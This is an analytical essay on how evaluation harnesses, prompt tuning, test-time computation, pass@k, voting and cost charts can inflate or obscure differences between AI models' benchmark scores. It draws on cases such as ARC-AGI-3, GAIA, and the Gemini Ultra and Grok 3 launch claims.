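| 78 | 46 | −4 | 28 |

In the last row, the new model is worse than the old one, yet the card still shows a rise of 24 points. A developer that owns both the old model and the new harness can usually run them together, which is enough to tell these four cases apart. Measuring the interaction between model and harness requires a fourth run, with the new model in the old harness.

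Published figures sometimes cover three of the four combinations of two models and two harnesses, as they do for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic's switch to a new harness raised Opus 4.8's score by 8.1 points, while Fable 5 scored only 1.6 points higher than Opus 4.8 in the new harness. Without a score for Fable 5 in the earlier harness, we can't tell whether the switch affected both models equally.

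Testers can't get rid of an interaction by adding more tasks. In the framework that Hardy and colleagues use, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches this limit as the number of tasks grows:

reliability = M / (M + I/n)

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, I is the variance of the model–harness interaction, and n is the number of harnesses. If M and I are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks there are, while four harnesses give 0.8. A harness's equal boost to every model doesn't enter the formula, because it leaves the models' order unchanged. The researchers estimate that, with the harnesses in their data, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

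### Three standards of fairness

The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in one common harness. Outsiders can then repeat the test, and a company can't raise its score by assigning more engineers to the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, took this position when it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system for the task. A result from one hand-made harness supports this concern. Claude Opus 4.6 used it to score 97.1% on a game environment that the harness's makers knew, but scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

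A common harness measures how models perform under one set of conditions, which may suit some models better than others. The same code can also treat models differently. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general office and research tasks. A software fault affected Anthropic's models in particular, and in one harness Claude Opus 4.7 finished only 82% of its attempts at the harder level, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished all of theirs. Counting the unfinished attempts as wrong answers would have lowered the model's score because of the software fault.

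A shared harness may also change between generations. ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to an update of the foundation's default prompt that more explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. A later model tested with the new prompt would have had slightly more help than one tested before the change.

Some would instead run each model in the harness that suits it best, because people who buy a powerful model want software that works well with it, and the best software differs from model to model. At GAIA's harder level, Starace found that a harness with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles beat a simple loop for Anthropic's models but not for those from Google and OpenAI, so running every model in either harness would have favoured some developers' models. The best-harness standard is also clearly right for testing dangerous abilities, since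 an attacker can use whatever works.

"Best" can only mean the best anyone has found so far. A high score may reflect a clever harness, a well-funded developer or months of trial and error. When each company uses its own harness, readers can't separate these factors from the model's quality. Judging by Opus 4.6's scores of 97.1% and 0%, a harness may even contain part of the solution.

The remaining standard is equal tuning effort. A tester might allow each model two weeks of an engineer's time and the same number of trial runs on practice tasks, then freeze the settings before the real test. This addresses the most likely source of bias, which is that people work harder on their own model than on a rival's. The result estimates what a competent team could get from each model in a given time, which many buyers would find more useful than a bare model score or a record set by specialists.

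But engineers who already know a model get more done in two weeks, and an old model may come with a year of tricks that nobody counts. Equal tuning time also favours models that are easy to handle over models that would improve more with longer work. Few testers publish their hours, so readers can rarely check whether the time was equal. Starace gives one example from METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and did lighter work on the rest.

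### How tuning can inflate or hide a gain

A developer who tunes only the new model will overstate its progress. The opposite mistake is easier to miss. When a developer reuses prompts that its engineers wrote for the old model, the test looks scrupulously fair, but the new model may do worse than it could. In the following invented example, prompts are the only thing that changes:

| | Plain prompts | Prompts tuned for the old model | Prompts tuned for the new model |
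|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| New model | 55 | 57 | 65 |

The new model scores 5 points higher than the old one when both get plain prompts, and also when each gets prompts tuned for it. If the developer tunes prompts for the new model but uses plain prompts for the old one, the gain appears to be 15 points. If both models get the prompts tuned for the old model, the new one appears to be 3 points worse, and if both get the prompts tuned for the new model, it appears to be 13 points better.

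In those last two comparisons, the developer kept the prompts identical and still got misleading results. This could happen when a prompt tells the model to spell out every step, which might help an older model but waste computation in a newer one that already reasons before it answers. I expect the problem to be worse when the generations are further apart, though a developer can catch it by trying a few prompts written for the new model.

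### Astra and Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays turn-based puzzle games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human, so it isn't simply the share of games won. When GPT-6 Astra launched in early September 2026, the foundation published two sets of results for it in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Three of the six effort settings, with the cost of each run:

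| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

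ARC Prize reports both because it thinks they measure different things. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill a human can, should succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. In its launch post, OpenAI claimed the 99.9% and described it as the limit of what the test can measure. ARC Prize called Astra a major step forward but declined to call it AGI.

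OpenAI had already argued against the common harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of that record. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

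OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its argument is good. It trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes that reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. Retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because Astra also gained more than 60 points from the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little hidden reasoning to retain.

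François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The article also describes a dispute over whether the official test used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Claude's interface already offered. If it did, the common harness gave Claude an advantage.

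The closest match for Claude Opus 5's 30.16% is Astra's 54.8% in the Standard harness at high effort, which puts Astra about 25 points ahead. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a score for high effort only, because the foundation had little time for testing. The report doesn't name the harness, but it was almost certainly the Standard one, since ARC Prize began reporting the Provider Adapter with Astra. The lead grows to 32.5 points if Astra's best Standard score is used, and to nearly 70 if the 99.9% is used.

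Even the 25-point comparison is imperfect. Each company defines its own "high" effort setting, so the two settings may not use the same amount of computation. The testing policy in ARC Prize's *ARC Prize Verified* limits a run to $10,000, but Astra's high-effort run cost four times that. If the limit applied to Opus 5, Astra also had a bigger budget. The foundation uses a single run instead of an average, so some of the gap could be luck, though probably not much.

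The lead disappears when each model uses the best available harness. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own open-source harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same model completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. A vendor's claim deserves less trust than ARC Prize's own measurement, and these harnesses may give more help than Astra's adapter did. Still, these results are a good reason not to read the 70-point gap as a gap between models. Nobody can apply the equal-effort standard here, because the companies haven't published how much work went into each setup.

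The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, as The Next Web pointed out after making the mistake in its own launch coverage. With both models in the Standard harness, the gain is 54.9 points, which is still very large, but the mismatched scores make it 92.1. A fair comparison using the Provider Adapter would need Sol's score with it on the same games, which is missing. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used instead, because that result comes from the public games, but it suggests that the missing score would be well above 7.8%.

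The Decoder's headline compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, although the two scores came from different harnesses and, it seems, different sets of games. But a reader who relied only on Sol's official 7.8% would have badly underestimated what the model could do with two ordinary settings turned on.

By late November, the single ARC-AGI-3 column in ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6 at 99.95% and Opus 5 at 30.16%, with no harness label on either score, although the foundation's policy promises clear labels. The same column lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Anthropic's models appear to have gained more than 67 points between July and November, but readers can't tell from the column how much of that gain came from a change of harness. Rerunning Opus 5 in the harness used for Fable 5.2 would show how much.

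## How far can the surrounding software alone move a score?

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are an extreme case. On GAIA's more ordinary office and research tasks, Starace found that changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. Other studies seem to contradict this, finding that rankings hold steady across harnesses and that safety scores barely change. Differences in what each study compared explain most of the apparent disagreement.

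### Five models in three harnesses

Starace's simplest harness was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between thinking about the next step and using a tool. In the plan-first harness, the model writes a plan without any tools, then starts afresh with the plan and access to the tools. In the three-role harness, the same model serves as a planner, an actor that does the work, and a rater that reviews the answer and can send it back. Starace ran each combination of model and harness three times on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), and marked the answers with GAIA's own scoring program. Starace had preregistered the predictions.

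The software fault in the Claude runs began partway through, when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own software development kit couldn't read. It ended 314 attempts, all in the three-role or plan-first harness. The table gives the percentage of Level 2 answers that were right, excluding those attempts. The figures in brackets count them as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Three-role | Plan-first |
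|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 (69.8) | 82.4 (65.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 (62.0) | 71.0 (59.7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 (42.6) | 24.5 (22.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The 28-point gap is the difference between Opus's scores of 83.7% and 55.8%. It shrinks to 14 points if the crashes count as wrong answers. A tester who counted every attempt would have published the 14-point gap, and anyone using that software at the time would have met the same failures. The 28-point gap is an estimate of the difference with the harness's fault repaired, and it assumes that the lost attempts would have succeeded as often as the others.

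That assumption is a little generous. The fault tended to appear after the testing software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long conversation, so the lost attempts were probably longer than average and may have been on harder questions. Opus lost 43 of its 258 attempts in the three-role harness to the fault, so the gap could range from 14 points, if all 43 would have failed, to just under 31, if all would have succeeded.

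Starace also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of each question. With the crashes left out, Opus's odds of a right answer across both levels were about 3.3 times as high in the three-role harness as in ReAct, so the mix of questions doesn't seem to explain the gap. Another version of the analysis, limited to questions that every combination completed at least once, gives a gap of 13.7 points. It still counts the crashed attempts on those questions as wrong, so it doesn't necessarily support the lower figure.

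With crashes excluded, a different model comes first in each harness: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in the three-role harness and Gemini in the plan-first one. GPT-5.5 leads Opus by about 21 points in ReAct and trails it by about 6 in the three-role harness, although the smaller difference could be due to chance.

Starace's ReAct also had different tools, which is a serious problem for the 28-point figure. It had a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Some of Opus's gain may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the harness organises the work. The three-role and plan-first harnesses share their tools, so comparing them is cleaner. Opus's scores differ by only 1.3 points between the two, but Haiku scores 26 points higher in the three-role harness than in the plan-first one, and Gemini scores 11 points lower. The Haiku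 and Gemini differences are the best evidence in the study that organisation alone can matter. Separating the effects of tools and organisation is less important for someone reading a system card, since a harness normally comes with its tools and both can change between cards.

The better results didn't come from more work. Averaged over the five models at Level 2, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt and took 151 seconds, while the plan-first harness made 6.4 calls and took 93 seconds. Some of ReAct's extra calls probably come from the browser, which needs more steps than a search tool. When a tool failed partway through, the models still reached a right answer 38% of the time in ReAct and 57% of the time in the three-role harness.

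Starace switched the models' reasoning off because its cost was hard to predict, although the registered study plan had it on. A written plan may partly substitute for reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on, as people normally use these models. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, so some models may have seen them in training. Only 5,907 of the planned 6,255 attempts finished, and all the missing ones were by Claude models. Starace worked alone, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the study with reasoning on and the same tools throughout.

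Even so, 28 points is consistent with earlier work. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Starace predicted that they would. The idea is plausible, since a capable model might find its way around clumsy software that would defeat a weaker one. If it were true, harness effects would matter less with each generation, and comparisons between new models would slowly become safer. These are the gaps between each model's best and worst harness, in points, with the crashes left out:

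| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction holds at Level 1 but fails at Level 2, where the strongest model has the largest gap. A ceiling at Level 1 may explain this. Opus answers 81% to 84% of Level 1 questions correctly in every harness, and no model in the study exceeds 85%, so a better harness can add little. At Level 2, Opus scores 56% with ReAct, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Good organisation may also help more on hard tasks, and a stronger model may make better use of it. Starace's data can't separate the two explanations.

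The gap between a model's best and worst scores also doesn't show whether a more structured harness helped or hurt. Both of the more structured harnesses raise Opus well above its ReAct score. For Haiku, the three-role harness adds 19 points and the plan-first harness subtracts 7, perhaps because Haiku writes plans it can't carry out. Some of the gap will always be due to chance, because it can never be negative. None of the differences between GPT-5.5's harnesses is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the harness may hardly matter for this model on this test.

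Readers comparing generations can't apply a standard correction for a change of harness, because the gap between models varies with the harness. Opus beats Sonnet by 3.5 points in ReAct, 9.3 in the three-role harness and 11.4 in the plan-first one. A developer who knew how much a new harness had helped Sonnet still couldn't work out how much it would help Opus.

It is also hard to predict which harness suits which task. Starace expected the plan-first harness to do especially well on questions with attached documents. It did so in one of ten comparisons with ReAct, and that result disappeared when the crashes were excluded. The test was weak, however, because there were only 16 such questions.

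### Ranking systems and ranking models

Starace's experiment covers particular models and harnesses, while Hardy and colleagues asked how much of a ranking would stay the same with other tasks and harnesses. Most of their data comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where a Princeton group publishes results task by task. The HAL data covers nearly 30,000 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, counting the same model at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. Hardy and colleagues checked some conclusions on a smaller collection, the Harbor Index.

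Their method divides the variation in results into parts. When the aim is to rank models on one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + I/n + E/(t × n))

As in the formula for unlimited tasks, M stands for lasting differences between models, I for the model–harness interaction and n for the number of harnesses. T is the variance from some models suiting some tasks better than others, t is the number of tasks, and E is the remaining variance, including luck. The researchers measure the variances on a log-odds scale, not in percentage points. Only M is signal. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × n) but not I/n, so I/n sets the ceiling.

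Suppose M, T and I are all 1 and E is 3.3 (invented numbers), and a tester can afford 100 runs per model:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.81 |

The number of runs is the same in every row. Each extra harness takes time to set up, so using ten would rarely be worth it, but adding a second takes little work and brings the largest single improvement.

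If the aim is to rank complete systems, a model that gets on well with its harness really is a better system, and the interaction becomes part of the signal:

reliability = (M + H + I) / (M + H + I + (T + J + E)/t)

H is the variance between harnesses in general, and J is the variance from some harnesses suiting some tasks better than others. Every source of noise now shrinks as the tester adds tasks. If H and J are also 1, 100 tasks give a reliability of 0.98 for comparing systems, but the same results from a single harness give a reliability of 0.49 for comparing models.

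The estimates for the nine HAL benchmarks follow this pattern. The lowest reliability for models is 0.148, on Online-Mind2Web, in which models carry out tasks on live websites. Reliability here is a squared correlation, so the correlation between the models' measured standing and their lasting standing is only about 0.38. The benchmark already has 300 tasks, and an unlimited supply would raise its reliability to just 0.153. Only two of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, could get past 0.75 by adding tasks.

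Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly drawn harnesses would agree on the ranking of the models. Their estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where models try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web of 0.004 to 0.577, because HAL has only two or three harnesses per benchmark and 11 of the 13 appear on only one benchmark each. That is too few to reliably estimate how much harnesses vary in general.

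Low reliability also doesn't prove that the harness has a large effect. M is small when the compared models are nearly equal, and then even a modest interaction outweighs it. HAL includes both weak and strong models. A system card usually compares a few flagships that are much closer together, so its ranking of the underlying models could well be less reliable than HAL's on the same test.

A new harness may change which tasks a model solves while hardly changing its average score. The researchers estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. Two system cards with the same score may therefore describe systems that fail at different tasks.

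Spreading a test over several benchmarks improves the reliability of a model ranking more than adding tasks to one. With the same number of tasks, projected reliability rises from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 across all nine. Rankings that account for tasks and harnesses also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than simple average scores did, with a mean rank agreement of 0.79 versus 0.46, where 1 is perfect. However, each of those comparisons covered only 6 to 20 models, and the researchers can't rule out chance in any of them.

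### Why rankings can look stable

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that when the harness changes, predictions of scores become inaccurate but rankings hold. At first this seems to contradict the low figures for models.

Ndzomga wanted to make benchmark testing cheaper. Testing one system on HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified typically costs $163 and can cost $1,600, so it would be useful to know whether half the tasks give the same ranking as the full set. The data cover 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, seven of them from HAL. In the relevant test, Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using the results from every harness but one, then used only that subset to rank the systems in the remaining harness. This ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking on the full benchmark, and about 90% of pairs of systems were in the same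 order. These figures are for the best task-selection method on each benchmark, and the average correlation across all methods was 0.87.

Predicting the scores themselves went less well. The predictions explained 65% of the variation between systems when Ndzomga held out a whole harness, compared with 90% when holding out one system at a time.

But Ndzomga compares a short test with a long one in the same harness, and never compares rankings across harnesses. In Starace's data, GPT-5.5 is ahead of Opus in ReAct and behind it in the three-role harness. Half the questions might reproduce the order in each harness exactly. Ndzomga's method would then show perfect stability, even though changing the harness had reversed the result.

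Ndzomga also ranks systems, which Hardy and colleagues find easy to rank, and a short test is enough when reliability is already 0.94 or higher. Both findings can hold for one benchmark, as they do for Online-Mind2Web. A subset of its tasks ranks systems with a correlation above 0.90, even in a harness that was not used to choose the subset, yet Hardy and colleagues report their lowest reliability for models on this benchmark.

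A distortion that shifts or stretches every score alike leaves the order of models unchanged, so Ndzomga argues that rankings are safer than scores. But the model–harness interaction raises some models' scores more than others', so it can change the order. Stable rankings are also little help with developers' danger thresholds, which depend on how capable a model is rather than whether it beats a competitor. Hardy and colleagues found scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

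### Safety tests

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models through four safety tests, first directly and then in three harnesses, and analysed 60,112 answers. The tests cover social bias, truthfulness, misjudged refusals and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The ReAct harness and a harness in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both drops are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

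Differences in the tasks explain part of the contrast with Starace. To answer a GAIA question, a model often has to search the web, read files and run programs, and the harness determines how it does so. Gringras mostly used multiple-choice questions that a model can answer at once. The ReAct harness offered a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the text of the question, but the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs, and the harness did almost nothing in the rest.

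Averaging explains more of the difference between the two studies. Gringras's third harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate call of the model and then combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, but on the sycophancy questions Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 gained 18.8. Starace's results would also look mild if averaged. Across all five models, the three-role harness beats the plan-first one by only about 3 points at Level 2, although Haiku scores 26 points higher with it and Gemini 11 points lower. A system card compares particular models, so the effects on individual models are what matter, and the two studies largely agree on those.

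Gringras also reports that the harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The harness figure has the same problem, because if a harness helps some models and hurts others, the effects largely cancel when combined into a single number.

Gringras attributes the map-reduce result to missing answer options. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the options out, so the separate calls received an open question. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained marked options before the split, and at most five still did at any one position afterwards. On identical sycophancy items, the models scored 19.6 points higher with open questions than with multiple choice, but on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower. Gringras extracted the chosen option to score multiple-choice answers and used an AI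 judge for open ones, so these gaps include any difference between the two scoring methods.

Starace sums up this work as showing that harness effects on safety are small once the format is held constant. The evidence is a separate experiment with 4,400 answers from five models, in which the harness gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers passed with the harness and the same number passed without it. With open questions, 837 passed with the harness and 843 without. This is a very clear null result, but only for a harness that adds no tools and removes nothing from the question. The experiment can't show how a harness would affect a model's conduct over hours of work with access to real systems, which is where developers now worry most about safety.

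The results may also be biased towards Claude Opus 4.6, because Gringras built most of the testing software with that model, which was also one of the models tested. The map-reduce finding holds when Opus is left out. Gringras concludes that a model needs a separate safety test in each configuration people will use. This conclusion calls for more testing than "harness effects are small" would suggest, and it better fits the large differences between models.

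### Time limits, machines and failed connections

A harness depends on the speed and memory of the computer it runs on and on a connection to the company that serves the model, and it usually runs under a time limit. These conditions can affect scores. Starace's crashes lowered Opus's score in the three-role harness by 14 points, more than Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro.

Other failures in the same experiment are harder to classify. In 33 attempts the conversation grew too long for the model to accept, and 27 of these were Haiku in the three-role harness. Nine attempts failed because Anthropic accepts at most 100 pages of a PDF. A customer would run into both limits, so a comparison of systems should count them as failures, but these failures are weak evidence of how well the model reasons. Starace's account also ran out of credit, and Anthropic's service rejected 1,446 requests.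 Starace removed these and reran the attempts, but a less careful tester could have scored them as wrong answers.

Time limits can change a ranking even when nothing malfunctions. As an invented example, suppose that model A solves 70% of a set of tasks when it has unlimited time, but needs more than an hour for a quarter of those it solves. Model B solves 64% and needs more than an hour for a tenth of those. With a one-hour limit, A scores 52.5% and B scores 57.6%. A slower computer has much the same effect as a shorter limit if the tasks involve running large programs. Harnesses also differ in speed. At Level 2, ReAct took over 60% longer per attempt than the plan-first harness. Starace counted an attempt that ran out of time without an answer as wrong, so a tighter limit would probably have lowered ReAct's score more than the plan-first harness's.

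One way to deal with such changes is not to compare scores across them. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents optimise programs, doesn't compare scores between its versions 1.0 and 1.1. Between the two, its developers changed the platform on which they run the evaluation, revised the task descriptions and checking programs, gave two models a different harness and altered the reasoning effort of two others. Because they made these changes together, readers can't tell from the published scores how much the new platform affected them.

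## How much of a gain comes from more computation at test time?

Test-time computation is the computing done while a model answers. A developer can raise a score by using more of it, without retraining the model. The simplest way is to raise the reasoning effort so the model thinks for longer. A tester can also allow several attempts at each task, run many copies of the model as a team, or let the model write more per turn, as Anthropic did on OSWorld-Verified. thezvi reports a test of Claude models translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With the largest team size, Fable 5.2 raised the best Claude score from 21% to 35%, and a team of 1,000 agents then finished the proof in 30 hours.

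If a new model also gets a bigger budget than the old one, the table credits the model with whatever the budget bought.

### Several attempts and majority votes

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

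pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 40% of the time fails three times in a row with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so its pass@3 is about 78%. A chart that compared this 78% with a single-attempt score of 40% would seem to show a huge advance, even if both scores came from the same model.

Real benchmarks usually give less than the formula predicts, because some tasks are much harder than others. In each row of this invented example, the model averages 40% per attempt:

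| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on every task | 40% | 78% |
| 70% on half the tasks, 10% on the other half | 40% | 62% |
| 100% on two-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 40% | 40% |

In the last row, extra attempts don't help, because the model either always solves a task or never does. Attempts at one task can also fail for a shared reason, such as a missing tool, a faulty grader or an ambiguous sentence that the model misreads every time. A tester should therefore calculate pass@k separately for each task from repeated runs. If two of five attempts succeed, there are ten ways to pick three of the five, and only one contains no success. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 90%, and the tester then averages the estimates across all tasks.

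The notation for repeated runs is easy to misread. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports "pass@1 over 3 rollouts" for CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications. This normally means the average success rate over three runs, not the best of three. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* likewise lists up to five repeats for tests scored by pass@1. Such repeats make the average steadier without raising it.

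Another result in the GPT-5.6 card, from a protein test, is harder to interpret. The model is given five candidates, only one of which binds to the target, but isn't told how many bind. OpenAI reports a pass@4 of 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Picking one candidate at random on each of four tries would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Either the models seldom name exactly one candidate or OpenAI counts passes more strictly than usual. OpenAI doesn't define the measure beside the table.

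In a majority vote, the tester runs the model many times and submits the most common answer. Unlike pass@k, this doesn't assume there is a way to pick out the successful attempt. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and more votes make it worse. But if the wrong answers are scattered over hundreds of possible numbers, 40% is enough for the right one to win. Voting therefore helps most on tests like mathematics competitions, where wrong answers rarely match.

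### Gemini Ultra and Grok 3

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it claimed 90.0% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's score came from sampling 32 answers per question, while the GPT-4 score, published by OpenAI, came from a single answer to a prompt with five worked examples.

Google's technical report on Gemini gave scores for both models under each method. With the five-example prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. With Google's 32-sample method, GPT-4 scored 87.3%. Gemini Ultra therefore led by 3.6 points in the announcement and by 2.7 points when both models got 32 samples, but trailed by 2.7 points when both got five examples.

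The 32-sample method used the majority answer only if enough samples agreed, and otherwise took the model's direct answer without written reasoning. Google set the threshold for agreement separately for each model on practice questions. With a plain vote over 32 reasoned answers, Gemini Ultra reached only 85.0% while GPT-4 still reached 87.3%, which reversed their ranking even though the number of samples was the same.

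The dispute over Grok 3, which xAI launched in February 2025, was about scores produced by voting over 64 answers. xAI published a chart of results on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, on which Grok 3 scored 93% with voting and beat OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. The chart gave no voting score for o3-mini. TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) reported that both versions of Grok 3 scored below o3-mini when only each model's first answer counted. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared only OpenAI's own models. The researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had said what each score cost to produce.

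Developers still make claims that depend on extra sampling. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed everyone who had taken Anthropic's two-hour engineering exam, but it used "parallel test-time compute" and a 64,000-token thinking budget.

### Scores drawn as curves

A chart with a curve for each model is much better than a pair of bars. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI shows many results as curves across effort levels, and plots some against estimated cost and waiting time. It estimated both by simulation, using the models' behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI based the waiting times on its fast service but the costs on regular prices, so if the fast service costs extra, no customer can get those waiting times at those prices.

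Independent testers and launch announcements also plot score against cost. The cost axis is often logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The programmer Simon Willison describes an Artificial Analysis chart that runs from $0.02 to $3 per task, where the step from $0.02 to $0.20 is as wide as the step from $0.20 to $2. The chart's dotted "Pareto line" connects the models that no other model beats on both score and cost. On a logarithmic axis, a large saving for a heavy user can look small.

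Two curves can support several different claims, as these invented results show:

| Model and effort | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, low | 50 | 10,000 | $0.10 | 4 min |
| Old, medium | 56 | 20,000 | $0.20 | 8 min |
| Old, high | 60 | 40,000 | $0.40 | 16 min |
| New, low | 55 | 20,000 | $0.40 | 2 min |
| New, medium | 61 | 40,000 | $0.80 | 4 min |
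| New, high | 66 | 80,000 | $1.60 | 8 min |

The developer could truthfully advertise any of four differences between the new model and the old one, depending on what the comparison holds equal. The new model scores 6 points higher when both are set to "high", 1 point higher when each gets 40,000 tokens, 5 points lower when each costs 40 cents a task, and 10 points higher when each gets eight minutes.

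Comparing models at equal time suits someone waiting for an answer, and comparing them at equal cost suits someone paying for a million answers. Comparing them at equal token counts comes closer to measuring whether the new model thinks more productively, though a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. Cost is also an imperfect measure of technical progress, because a company can change its prices at any time.

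Effort labels are the worst basis for comparing models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 12 million tokens at "medium" over the full Intelligence Index, while Claude Fable 5.1 produced 13.1 million at "low". Labels don't match even between Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, also by Artificial Analysis, reports that "low" costs $1.10 per task on Opus 5 and $2.37 on Fable 5.1. A lower setting also isn't always cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness cost nearly twice as much with reasoning off as at maximum effort, presumably because a model that plans less makes more moves.

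Token counts and token prices can each mislead when used alone. Claude Opus 4.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.1 on the Artificial Analysis tests (48 million against 81 million), but its run cost more ($1,498 against $859). *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) compares Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on matching recordings to printed text. Opus 5 was cheaper per output token, but it wrote so much more that it cost 21% more per unit of work at its cheapest setting and 80% more at high effort. This was a small private test with a prompt written for Sol, so it is weak evidence about which model is better, but any bill depends on both the number of tokens and their price.

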